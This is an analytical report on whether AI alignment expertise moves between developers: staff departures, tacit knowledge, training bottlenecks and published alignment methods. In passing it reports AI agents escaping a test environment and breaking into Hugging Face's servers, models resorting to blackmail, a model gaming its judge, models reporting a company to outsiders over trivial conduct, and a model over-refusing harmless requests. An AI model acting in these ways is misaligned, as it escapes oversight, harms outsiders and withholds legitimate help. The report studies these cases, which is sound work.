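| Arrivals for each departure (Zeki Data, 2025 unless stated) | 22 | 5.7 | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 3 |

Neither firm separates alignment staff from other employees in the retention figures, and the reports describe those figures differently. Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) defines the 80% as the share of staff hired at least two years earlier who were still at Anthropic at the end of their second year. Nolan describes it as the rate for people hired over the last two years, which would include many who had had little time to leave.

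The arrivals ratio depends heavily on how fast a company is growing. Suppose two companies each have 100 researchers and each lose 10 in a year. One replaces them and stays at 100, so its ratio is 10 to 10, or 1. The other hires 110 and doubles in size, so its ratio is 110 to 10, or 11, even though researchers were equally willing to leave both companies. Anthropic's ratio of 22 is therefore stronger evidence of rapid hiring than of loyalty. The fall in Google DeepMind's ratio from about 12 in 2023 to about 2 may partly reflect slower growth.

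Even so, the general data on where researchers go is harder to dismiss, and it matches the direction in which the alignment researchers Leike, Vallone and Conmy moved.

### Leaving for independent work

Some researchers have left the developers for independent work. In late August 2026, Joe Benton quit Anthropic's safety team to join the independent institute METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton says he left mainly because he wanted to show that independent checks on developers are possible. Josh Engels left Google for independent safety research at about the same time, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

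Jacob Coxon's departure drew far more attention. He left Anthropic in September 2026, four months after moving there from OpenAI, and his public warning about the danger of AI received over 115 million views. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that neither company "is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were caught in a race. He also told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later.

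Distrust motivated these moves, as it had motivated the founders of Anthropic. In 2020 and 2024, people who distrusted one developer could go to another that seemed more careful. But Benton and Coxon were leaving the company that had benefited from a reputation for being careful, and both objected to the race among all the developers, so a job at a rival would not have resolved their objection.

Other resignations are weaker evidence about alignment expertise than they seem. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team called Safeguards Research at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter warning of a world "in peril". Anthropic told CNN (2026) that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its safeguards more broadly. Sharma planned to study poetry, so no other employer gained the skill that Anthropic lost. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week over its plan to show advertisements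 in ChatGPT. News reports covered the two resignations together, although hers was a dispute about a business model.

### The dismissal of three researchers at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dismissals followed an incident, disclosed by the company in July, in which a large group of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

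OpenAI told CBS News on 1 October that an investigation had confirmed that three employees mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). On 9 October, it described the matter as a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) summarises the letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and the public posts in which the three gave their side. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with it. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed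 that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. In the letter, the three also said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

The two accounts do not fully contradict each other. An employee can have permission to talk to an outside evaluator and still pass on information that company rules protect. A company can also enforce such a rule more strictly against people whose work is inconvenient. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without knowing what information the three shared and with whom, and OpenAI did not disclose this.

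### Governments and universities

Alignment researchers have also gone from companies into government. Paul Christiano helped develop RLHF, the training method based on people's preferences, while at OpenAI. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit from which METR later split off. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. Geoffrey Irving worked on alignment at OpenAI and then Google DeepMind before joining the UK's AI Security Institute, where he became chief scientist.

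Pay is unlikely to explain either choice. Nolan reports that some top researchers at OpenAI can earn more than $10 million a year, which no civil service will match. Government can offer other things, such as a public mission and access to models from several competing developers.

People also move from governments and independent institutes to companies. When Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper on monitoring the written reasoning of AI models, Korbak worked at the UK institute and Balesni at Apollo Research, an independent evaluator. Both were at OpenAI a little over a year later. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic in 2025 to work on beneficial uses of AI, so she brought experience of government more than alignment skill.

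Companies recruit researchers from universities early in their careers. Rohin Shah completed his doctorate at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and now leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team. Established professors have more ways to combine university and company roles. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto took leave to lead an alignment evaluation team at Anthropic, then returned to the university. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 while remaining a professor. These arrangements let universities keep people with inside knowledge of a developer, though confidentiality limits what they can teach.

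### What slows people down

Non-compete clauses stop departing employees from joining a rival for a set period. Google DeepMind has reportedly held some researchers to clauses lasting six to twelve months, during which they receive full salary but do no work. California does not enforce such clauses against employees, so they matter much more for DeepMind's London staff than for researchers in San Francisco. A ban on joining rival firms may still allow a researcher to move to a university or non-profit, so where the clauses are effective, they slow movement between developers more than movement away from them.

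Unvested shares discourage employees from leaving. A company promises shares when it hires someone, but the employee owns them only after they vest, at the end of a set period. Coxon said that the period at Anthropic was six months, and he resigned two months before it ended. A rival developer can compensate a new recruit for the shares they give up, but a non-profit usually cannot. Companies also pay staff to stay. OpenAI reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million, along with $20 million or more in extra equity, to staff whom Sutskever's new company was trying to hire.

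Once shares have vested, though, they can make leaving easier, because a researcher who is already wealthy can afford the lower pay at an institute. Coxon still held OpenAI shares when he gave up his Anthropic shares. Departing OpenAI employees once risked losing even vested shares if they refused to sign an exit agreement promising not to criticise the company. OpenAI abandoned that practice in May 2024 after it became public.

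Confidentiality limits what researchers can take with them more than it stops them from moving. A researcher who changes employer keeps the judgement gained from years of experiments but must leave behind the data, code and unpublished results. The dismissals at OpenAI suggest that someone can lose a job over a confidentiality mistake, or an alleged one, even when the job involves contact with outsiders.

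Immigration rules favour some moves over others. In the United States, many foreign researchers hold H‑1B visas, which tie them to an employer. Universities, unlike most companies, can sponsor these visas without regard to the annual limit. A foreign researcher may therefore have to win a place in a lottery to move from an American university to a company, but not to move the other way. Citizenship and security checks matter more for government work. Most American federal jobs are open only to citizens, and British security clearance normally requires several years of UK residence. These rules must exclude some alignment researchers from public bodies, since the field recruits internationally, but nobody seems to have counted how many.

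Ordinary recruitment can also be an obstacle. When Shah's team at Google DeepMind advertised several posts in July 2026, it asked applicants to fill in a separate form to bypass Google's AI screening of CVs, because Shah did not trust the screening to pick the right people.

### Whether the moves concentrate expertise

Concentration can mean that one company holds more of the expertise, or that the developers together hold more of it. Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic strengthened Anthropic and weakened OpenAI but did not change the developers' combined expertise. McAleese's 2025 list had 40 people at Anthropic and 90 at the four developers combined, out of 620 in the field. If five people moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic's share of the developers' staff would rise from 44% to 50%, and the developers' share of the field would stay at 15%. If five people instead left Anthropic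 for METR, both shares would fall, to 41% and about 14%.

Researchers' moves have probably concentrated expertise at Anthropic, which is concentration in the first sense. Both the named cases and the general data support this, and the gap between the companies in the data is large. It is much less clear whether the developers as a group are drawing people away from everyone else. Brundage, Adler, Benton, Engels, Christiano and Irving left companies for non-profits, independent research or government, while Korbak, Balesni and Shah moved in the opposite direction.

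Those named cases are good evidence of why particular people moved, but counting them would give a misleading picture of how many did, because newspapers report resignations by people with something alarming to say and seldom report that a company has hired a new graduate. If Anthropic's alignment staff followed the general pattern in Zeki's data, about 22 people would have joined for each one who left, most of them unknown to the public.

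None of the alignment researchers named here went from a leading developer to Meta, xAI or a Chinese company, a gap that matters for lagging developers. Schulman and Weng did go to Thinking Machines, a new developer. Of the people who left Google DeepMind, 21% went to Meta, and some of them may have known a good deal about post-training even if their job titles did not mention alignment.

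## The view that skilled people are what lagging developers lack

If experienced alignment researchers rarely move to lagging developers, those developers may have too few people who know how to do the work. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) start from a similar belief about the whole field in *How much technical talent is there?*, calling access to technical talent "the bottleneck" for alignment work.

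The strongest version of the argument begins with the claim that aligning a model involves many small decisions, such as which examples to train on and which test results to believe, and that few people have made enough of them to make them well. Papers describe what worked but leave out much of the judgement behind it. A developer without experienced staff can follow a published method but will struggle to tell whether it worked, because a model that behaves well and one that has only learned to pass the tests can get the same scores. More computing power would speed up such a developer's work without correcting its mistakes.

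### What written instructions leave out

The argument depends on tacit knowledge. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, defines this as ability that scientists can pass on through personal contact but cannot set out, or have not yet set out, in formulas, diagrams or instructions (Collins 2001, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*). The definition therefore includes some knowledge that someone could still write down.

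Collins's best-known example is the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. It was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins traced how seven British laboratories learned to make one. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or had taken on someone from a laboratory that had one.

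Another British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, but it failed and they gave up. Even the experts often did not know which details mattered. A Canadian scientist learned only from experience that one laboratory's laser depended on a property of its transformer that people had thought insignificant. Newcomers also worried about details that did not matter. One laboratory struggled to machine its electrodes to a precise mathematical curve, but another laboratory's roughly filed electrodes worked, and so did the lengths of aluminium banister rail that an American laboratory used.

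Scientists withheld some of the missing knowledge. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article never contained enough for anyone else to build the device, and some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A later article did include scale drawings and part numbers, but an American laboratory that planned to follow it still telephoned the authors first, and changed the electrode material as a result.

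Collins's study only partly supports the idea that a lagging developer must hire experts. Of the twelve transfers of knowledge he mapped, only four involved someone moving for a long period. The others relied on shorter contact, which rival AI companies might find harder to arrange than physicists did. Contact can also be slow to come about. In Collins's later case, Western laboratories took about twenty years to match Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating, and he blames the delay partly on missing tacit knowledge.

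Nuclear weapons design shows how much a field can still depend on judgement even when a government pays to have everything recorded. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie reports interviews that he and Graham Spinardi held with American weapons designers. The designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but said they still needed experience to know which parts of a program to trust. One had tried to write a secret textbook and given up because the subject was "too dynamic". A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

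The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of an American bomb, but copying it still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. The Soviet Union also had to build an industry to produce plutonium, which weakens this case as evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge. Mackenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, point out that Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several British scientists had worked on the American project. Britain's experienced people evidently did not remove the other obstacles.

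MacKenzie and Spinardi give further reasons for caution. Their interviewees had an interest in stressing the value of experience, since some were resisting a ban on nuclear tests. Simple bombs also require less judgement than the advanced designs these people worked on, and every country's first test seems to have succeeded. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a secret American experiment in which three young physicists, chosen for their ignorance of the subject, designed a weapon using only public information. They produced only a paper design, however, so the experiment left out the practical work that had delayed the Soviet engineers.

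In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis concludes that a weapons programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to be stopped by the lack of it. He adds that equipment can replace personal skill. Copying DNA by the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) once required a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories can now buy a machine that does it. If alignment is similar, a lagging developer without experienced staff could eventually learn to align its models, but perhaps only after releasing several badly aligned ones.

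### Whether alignment work has the same character

The most direct evidence comes from 23 interviews that the training programme MATS held with hiring managers, research leaders and funders in late 2025. MATS describes "research taste" as perhaps the most essential and elusive skill. It means the ability to spot promising directions, choose projects of a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance.

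MATS also distinguishes research at frontier developers from the work of applying the results to a product. People who apply them have to correct one fault without causing others, for instance by making harmful answers rarer without making the model worse at writing code. According to MATS, this work "cannot be studied outside frontier labs", so a newcomer would have to learn it on the job, much as the laser builders did.

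These accounts have limits. MATS presents its report as a synthesis of impressions, and its interviewees described the people they would like to hire without measuring what those people achieve. MATS also has a stake in the subject, since it trains researchers and asks for donations to do so. Its report uses the word "tacit" only for knowledge of how government works. Outsiders may be unable to learn production work simply because companies keep their models and training data private. If so, someone could write down much of the missing knowledge.

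Some of the alignment work at the leading developers is consistent with the interviews. The testers who thought OpenAI's flattering GPT‑4o update felt slightly off had noticed something the company's tests had missed. But experiments at Anthropic suggest that careful measurement can replace some intuition. Kutasov and colleagues found which steps in preparing their training examples mattered by leaving steps out and measuring the effect on misconduct. A competent team with no special feel for alignment could have run the same comparison if it had a test that detected the misconduct.

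Alignment may need experienced people to find such a test even more than laser building did. A laser either worked or did not, so Collins could easily see whether a laboratory had succeeded, and the British physicists who failed knew it and could ask for help. But a developer whose model passes a weak set of tests may not know that anything is wrong. Even experienced staff can miss serious faults, as Anthropic's did in their first review of Claude Mythos Preview.

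The closest parallel to the failed copy of the laser would be a developer that carefully followed a published alignment method and still got a badly behaved model. Companies have little reason to announce such failures, and few outsiders can find them. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes a "near-absence" of institutionalised independent verification in alignment research. Even a public failure might be hard to interpret. *Replication after Collins*, a study of psychologists who repeat one another's experiments, found that they still had to settle what counts as the same experiment and the same result.

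The comparison with lasers and weapons is therefore plausible, but it rests more on what practitioners say about their work than on any direct test.

### Many trainees, few people to train them

Many people want to become alignment researchers. The usual way in is a fellowship, a few months of funded research under a mentor. A May 2026 review of hiring in the field projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish fellowships that year, more than three times McAleese's 2025 total for technical safety research. Some people complete more than one fellowship, so the number of newcomers is probably smaller.

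Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS accepted 33% in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Pivotal, a smaller programme, usually accepts around 3%. Each MATS fellow in autumn 2026 received ten weeks of mentoring, $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing (MATS (2026)).

Most fellows seem to stay in the field. About 80% of the people who went through MATS before 2025 now work on AI safety, and 10% have founded organisations. MATS is unusually prestigious, so other programmes may do less well. Pivotal's 129 alumni have gone to places including Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and several non-profits. Some went to Anthropic's fellowship, which is another training programme, so a programme's good outcomes can include further training.

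Junior researchers can do valuable work with good supervision. Anthropic credits its fellows with a study in which models from several companies resorted to blackmail and other harmful behaviour. Other fellows studied "subliminal learning", in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. In one example, a model that preferred owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too.

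Employers have more trouble finding people to supervise this work. MATS's interviewees said that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers. Organisations therefore prefer people who need little supervision, and rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues. The May 2026 review also found a shortage of senior researchers, and especially of research managers. An earlier comment on *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024) quotes Anthropic's interpretability team as saying that a lack of managers was likely to limit its growth.

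A small calculation shows why more applicants do not solve this. Let S be the number of senior researchers who can train others, k the number of juniors each can supervise at once, and T the number of years a junior needs before working independently. The number of people trained each year is then

N = S × k / T

Suppose 200 such seniors each supervise two juniors at a time, and training takes two years. They can train 200 people a year (200 × 2 / 2). If 2,000 people finish fellowships, only one in ten can get this further training, and doubling the number of fellows to 4,000 would not train anyone extra. If one in ten of the newly trained people can supervise others, the field gains 20 seniors a year. At that 10% growth rate, the number of seniors doubles in about seven years.

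These figures are invented, but the formula helps explain how fellowships can grow while senior staff remain scarce. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, and is moving to three cohorts a year, which at that size would mean about 360 fellows a year. It can train this many because a fellowship lasts weeks, which makes T very small. Turning a fellow into an independent researcher takes longer, and MATS's interviewees complained that three months is often too short even to tell whether someone can work independently or only does well under close supervision.

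A shortage of willing mentors may not be the only limit, however. For its winter 2026 programme, MATS accepted only 27% of mentor applicants. It may have rejected the rest because they were not good enough, or because it lacked the money or space for more fellows. In the second case, some senior people in the field have time to mentor that is going unused.

For a lagging developer, the first few senior hires matter most. At the rates above, a developer with two seniors could train two people a year, while one with no seniors could train nobody, however many graduates applied. The second estimate is too pessimistic, because people can teach themselves. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had no experienced bomb designers to learn from, but they included many of the best scientists of their generation and had an enormous budget. Few alignment teams at lagging developers are likely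 to have comparable talent or money.

### Whether good engineers can stand in

If general skill in machine learning were enough, a lagging developer could draw on many more people. Schons and colleagues tested this idea by looking at consultancies, firms that do technical work for other companies. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, paid for the study.

The researchers collected names of firms from their own contacts, web searches, conference papers and a business database. They screened 2,121 firms and kept 403 that appeared to offer machine-learning consulting. These firms had about 3.27 million employees in total, most of whom did not work on machine learning. The researchers were looking for people who could build and train a language model from scratch, turn a written method into working code and find out why training had gone wrong.

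To estimate how many employees could do this, two reviewers read 585 CVs from LinkedIn and judged that 153 qualified. The researchers used these judgements to measure how accurately three keyword searches and three language models classified the CVs. They then combined the six methods in a statistical model that allowed for the methods' tendency to make the same mistakes. The combined method recognised 79% of the qualified people and wrongly accepted 7.4% of the others.

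Among 3.27 million people, an error rate of 7.4% would produce about 240,000 false matches. The researchers therefore had to assume in advance what share of staff would qualify at firms of each size, and their result depends heavily on those assumptions. A match multiplies the odds that someone qualifies by about 10.7 (0.79 / 0.074). If one employee in ten qualifies, the odds rise from 1:9 to 10.7:9, a chance of 54%. If one in a thousand does, the odds rise from 1:999 to 10.7:999, a chance of about 1%. The fourth column of the table gives this chance for each size of firm, treating the combined method as a single yes-or-no test.

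| Employees | Firms | Assumed share qualified | Chance that a match is correct | Estimated qualified staff (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 284 | 10% | 54% | 166 (28–420) |
| 100–999 | 76 | 5% | 36% | 398 (134–823) |
| 1,000–9,999 | 23 | 1% | 10% | 154 (32–446) |
| 10,000 or more | 20 | 0.1% | 1% | 401 (57–1,474) |

The overall estimate was 1,121 people, with an 80% range of 252 to 3,165. The method found nobody in 126 of the firms. A check on well-known AI companies suggests that it can badly undercount. It counted only 96 of OpenAI's 6,500 people as qualified, although each of the three language models had accepted at least 397. One likely reason is that the researchers had assumed a share of 1% for a firm of that size. That assumption may suit a consultancy better, but the total of 1,121 is best read as a rough guess that there are between a few hundred and a few thousand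 such people.

The second half of the study was a practical test. The researchers approached 97 companies, 57 of which were not among the 403. Twenty applied, and eight took part in a three-day trial in July and August 2025, each using the equivalent of two full-time people. They had to program a method for making a model forget selected information in stages and add it to an existing set of tests. Two machine-learning researchers scored the results. Correctness counted for 40% of the score, and the rest depended mainly on careful experiments, clean code and clear communication.

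Three companies scored above 90% and earned a recommendation for technical safety work. Two scored between 50% and 70% and earned a conditional one, and three failed. AI agents running on GPT‑5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 30% and 40%, but developers have since released far stronger models. The eight companies had volunteered and then passed a selection process, so consultancies in general shouldn't be expected to do as well. Still, the trial shows that some engineers outside the AI safety field can do a demanding piece of safety work to a high standard within days.

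The researchers, however, chose the method and supplied the code and the tests, so the engineers did not have to decide what to work on. Schons and colleagues report that even very capable consultancies preferred to have an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, set the goals and direct the research. Engineering skill could replace alignment experience in carrying out the plan, but the trial gives no reason to think it could also do so in making the plan.

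A lagging developer already employs good engineers, or it could not train large models. MATS found that frontier developers fill their production safety jobs largely from their existing engineering staff. A lagging developer could presumably do the same, so it may lack only a handful of people who can direct those engineers. Hiring a handful of people is easier than hiring hundreds, if those few are willing to join.

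The view that skilled people are what lagging developers lack depends on how much better those few people are than an ordinary alignment researcher, which is hard to estimate. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) compares AI systems with 28 people who have safety experience, but notes that these participants may not match the strongest researchers.

### Whether lagging developers have tried to hire

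Even a severe shortage across the field does not show that a particular developer tried to hire and failed. By Mentat's account, xAI had two or three safety staff in early 2026. It might have advertised more jobs at good pay and found nobody suitable, never advertised them, or made offers to researchers who refused because they did not trust its leaders. All of these would produce the same headcount, but training more researchers would clearly help only in the first case. In the third, new graduates might refuse as well.

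The evidence on hiring comes mostly from organisations other than AI developers, and it does not always point to a shortage of skilled people. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 with leaders and recruiters. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 applicants in a round who seemed ready to advance. Yet posts stayed empty for months, and some organisations openly preferred this to risking a bad hire. One applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team.

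Excessive caution in hiring could explain such vacancies just as well as a shortage of skilled people. The caution may be reasonable, though, since one organisation found that applicants with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly when given real tasks. Many of the jobs were also in operations or policy, where the shortage of senior alignment researchers is less relevant. Even in technical work, some of the limits on hiring come from employers. A few large, established organisations told MATS that they had room to grow but could not get approval for more posts.

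Meta's success in recruiting from Google DeepMind suggests that a company with a small alignment team can compete for AI researchers when it wants to. Such a company might still find alignment researchers harder to hire, since several have left employers they did not trust.

Hiring records would settle much of this. If a lagging developer offered senior alignment researchers the same pay and computing power as its other top researchers and still had not filled the posts after a year, that would be strong evidence that it lacked such researchers because it could not hire them. If it never opened the posts, a scarcity of candidates could not explain why it had so few.

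## The view that alignment methods spread without the people who devised them

A developer without experienced alignment researchers can still look up the main methods in published papers and use existing software, much of which is free. It can also copy good behaviour from another developer's model by training on its answers, without knowing how the model's makers achieved that behaviour. Devising a method may take rare skill and years of failed experiments, but followers don't have to repeat the failures. On this view, a lagging developer only needs to adopt what already exists, and it matters little how many experts work elsewhere.

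### Following a published recipe

The best-known recipe is RLHF, which OpenAI and Anthropic both described in detail in 2022. Once its model has learned from example answers, the developer has it write several answers to each of many prompts and pays people to pick the better ones. From these choices it trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score r. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

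P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted split is even, and if A scores 2 points higher, people are predicted to choose it about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the choices. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to make the original model write higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. A later variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on the pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

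Constitutional AI, which Anthropic also published in 2022, replaces many of the human choices with written principles. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the method's two stages. In the first, the model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against a principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. In the second, the model writes pairs of answers, and a feedback model receives each pair as a multiple-choice question with a randomly chosen principle. If the feedback model gives option A a probability of 60% and option B 20%, the pair gets a label of 75% for A (0.6 / 0.8). The rest of the process works like RLHF.

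Constitutional AI needs far fewer human raters, which makes it attractive to small developers. The Swiss AI Initiative used a similar approach for its model Apertus, with principles drawn from Swiss constitutional values, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026).

A developer that follows either recipe still has to supply the principles, prompts that resemble what its users will ask, people or models to judge the answers, computing power, and tests of whether the training worked. It also has to find settings that suit its own model. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this work in unusual detail. Reflection is an American company, and Beam is its first open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run.

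Reflection began with a ranked list of principles. Safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant come first and have no exceptions, accuracy and following instructions come next, and helpfulness is a default that users can adjust. For safety training, the company followed Deliberative Alignment, a method OpenAI researchers published in 2024. One model received Reflection's safety policy and a request, and wrote several answers with its reasoning. A judge model threw out answers that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model rewrote the reasoning so that it didn't read like a recitation of the policy. Reflection then trained its own model on the results with the policy removed, so that the model had to reason about the principles without seeing them.

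Reflection had a published method to follow but still had to find its own mistakes. To discourage guessing, its staff first graded factual answers on five levels, from confidently right to wrong, with hedged answers in between. The model learned to exploit the judge, which inferred confidence from the wording. The staff had to notice this before they could fix it by switching to three grades: 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under these grades, answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the model has a better than 50% chance of being right. Reinforcement learning also raised the model's refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% but lowered its willingness to answer harmless ones by 10.5%, and a later stage of training partly reversed both changes.

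Reflection's researchers also found a way to replace some of this trial and error with measurement. Suppose that a fraction π of a model's answers show some habit, and that the reward favours those answers by an amount g. The log-odds of the habit, L = ln(π / (1 − π)), then change during reinforcement learning at a rate of about

dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π)

where κη is a constant that the researchers estimated from a single completed run. If g is positive the habit spreads, and if g is negative it shrinks. Rare habits change slowly at first, because π(1 − π) is 0.25 when half of the answers show the habit and only about 0.01 when 1% do. A related formula predicted how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 training runs, with a correlation of 0.79, against 0.46 for a simpler predictor. The researchers used such forecasts to get rid of habits like needless formatting.

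Other developers can now use these formulas too, which is how expertise would spread according to this view. But the forecasts depend on measuring a habit in a few dozen groups of answers before training starts, so they would miss any habit that is too rare to appear there or that nobody thought to look for.

Reflection's founders, however, came from Google DeepMind, where one of them, Michael Laskin, had led work on reward models for Gemini, so the company is not a clear case of one without experts. He and his co-founder, Ioannis Antonoglou, may have brought with them some of the judgement that went into Beam.

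### Free tools for testing

Developers that adopt others' alignment methods also need tests, and several good ones are free. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a program that automates much of model auditing. A researcher describes in ordinary language what to look for, such as whether the model would resort to blackmail to protect its goals. An auditor model then invents a situation, plays the user, simulates any tools and can rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model scores the transcript for faults such as deception and sycophancy. In a pilot, Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 such instructions. Some models tried to report a fictional company to outsiders even when its supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets.

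Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures to stop models from noticing they are being tested. The third version can run tests with the instructions and surrounding software that a model has in real use. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, partly so that rival developers will trust the results.

The UK's AI Security Institute has done something similar with Inspect, a toolkit for building and scoring tests that it released in May 2024. The OECD's catalogue entry, *Inspect*, lists start-ups and AI developers among the toolkit's intended users. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests. Apollo Research dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, because the toolkit had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR also built its testing platform on Inspect. If specialists prefer the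 free tool to their own, a lagging developer would probably gain even more from it.

Testers need some knowledge that software does not supply. AISI says that much of the supporting work, such as running untrusted code safely, is "invisible, rarely documented", and that every serious team has had to develop it from scratch. AISI has since published an Engineering Playbook to pass this knowledge on, which suggests that at least some of it can be taught in writing.

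Users also have to decide what to measure. Petri comes with 173 scenarios and 38 scoring scales, some for traits such as humor. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used the 101 scenarios and 8 scales that suited its question. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* used a new scenario and scoring guide for each fault. Anthropic warned that its first 111 scenarios were too few to explore many unusual cases, and that using current AI models as auditors limits what the tests can find.

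### Rebuilding a method in the open

Leading developers have not published every method they use. They have described "character training", which gives a model a stable personality and set of values, in general terms, but have not disclosed the full procedure. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) presents a public version, developed using three small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) and 11 personalities ranging from loving and humorous to deliberately malicious.

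For each personality, the researchers wrote roughly ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts while following these statements, and the small model answered the same prompts without them. The researchers then used DPO to train the small model to prefer the larger model's answers. Finally, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on those too.

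To test how deep the change went, Maiya and colleagues had the original model answer a question and then asked the trained model to continue. They used a classifier to check whether the continuation fitted the intended personality. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

| Model | After imitating the larger model | After the self-written material as well |
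|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The trained personalities also held up better than those set only by instructions when users told the model to stop role-playing. Scores on general ability tests mostly changed little, except for the malicious personality, whose statements encouraged misleading answers.

This is good evidence that outsiders can rebuild a method from a general description, but weaker evidence that they can do so without experts, since one of the four researchers, Evan Hubinger, works at Anthropic. The models were also small, and AI judges did much of the scoring. Most importantly, the tests measured personality, and a model can stay warm and thoughtful throughout a conversation but still misbehave when it has access to a company's files.

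### Copying behaviour from another model

Distillation may require the least understanding of any method. A developer sends many prompts to a well-behaved model, the teacher, records the answers and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce them. If the teacher politely declines to help with a weapon, the student learns to decline politely too. The developer does not have to know what training produced the refusal.

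In a fuller form of distillation, the student is also trained on the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next word. Outsiders can get these probabilities from open-weight models but seldom from closed ones, so a developer copying a closed model such as Claude would normally have only its text.

Student models can sometimes learn a teacher model's caution without its excesses. *SafeSteer* (2026) pushed a teacher so hard towards refusing that it turned down nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The student models learned to refuse harmful requests without becoming unhelpful on the harmless ones.

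*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found a sharper limit. Broad behaviour passed from teacher to student even when the student trained only on number sequences the teacher had written, much as in the earlier owl experiment. Some teachers also had a hidden rule to refuse whenever a certain trigger appeared. They followed it almost perfectly, but students trained on their text inherited little of it. Students that learned from the teacher's full probabilities could inherit much more.

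Rare behaviour is hard to copy from text, in part because a sample of answers may contain no examples of it. Suppose a teacher model behaves especially carefully in a situation that comes up once in 100,000 prompts, and a developer collects its answers to 50,000 random prompts. The chance that the collection contains no example is about 61% (0.99999^50,000). A developer that knew about the situation could ask about it directly, but that knowledge is part of what the developer hoped to do without.

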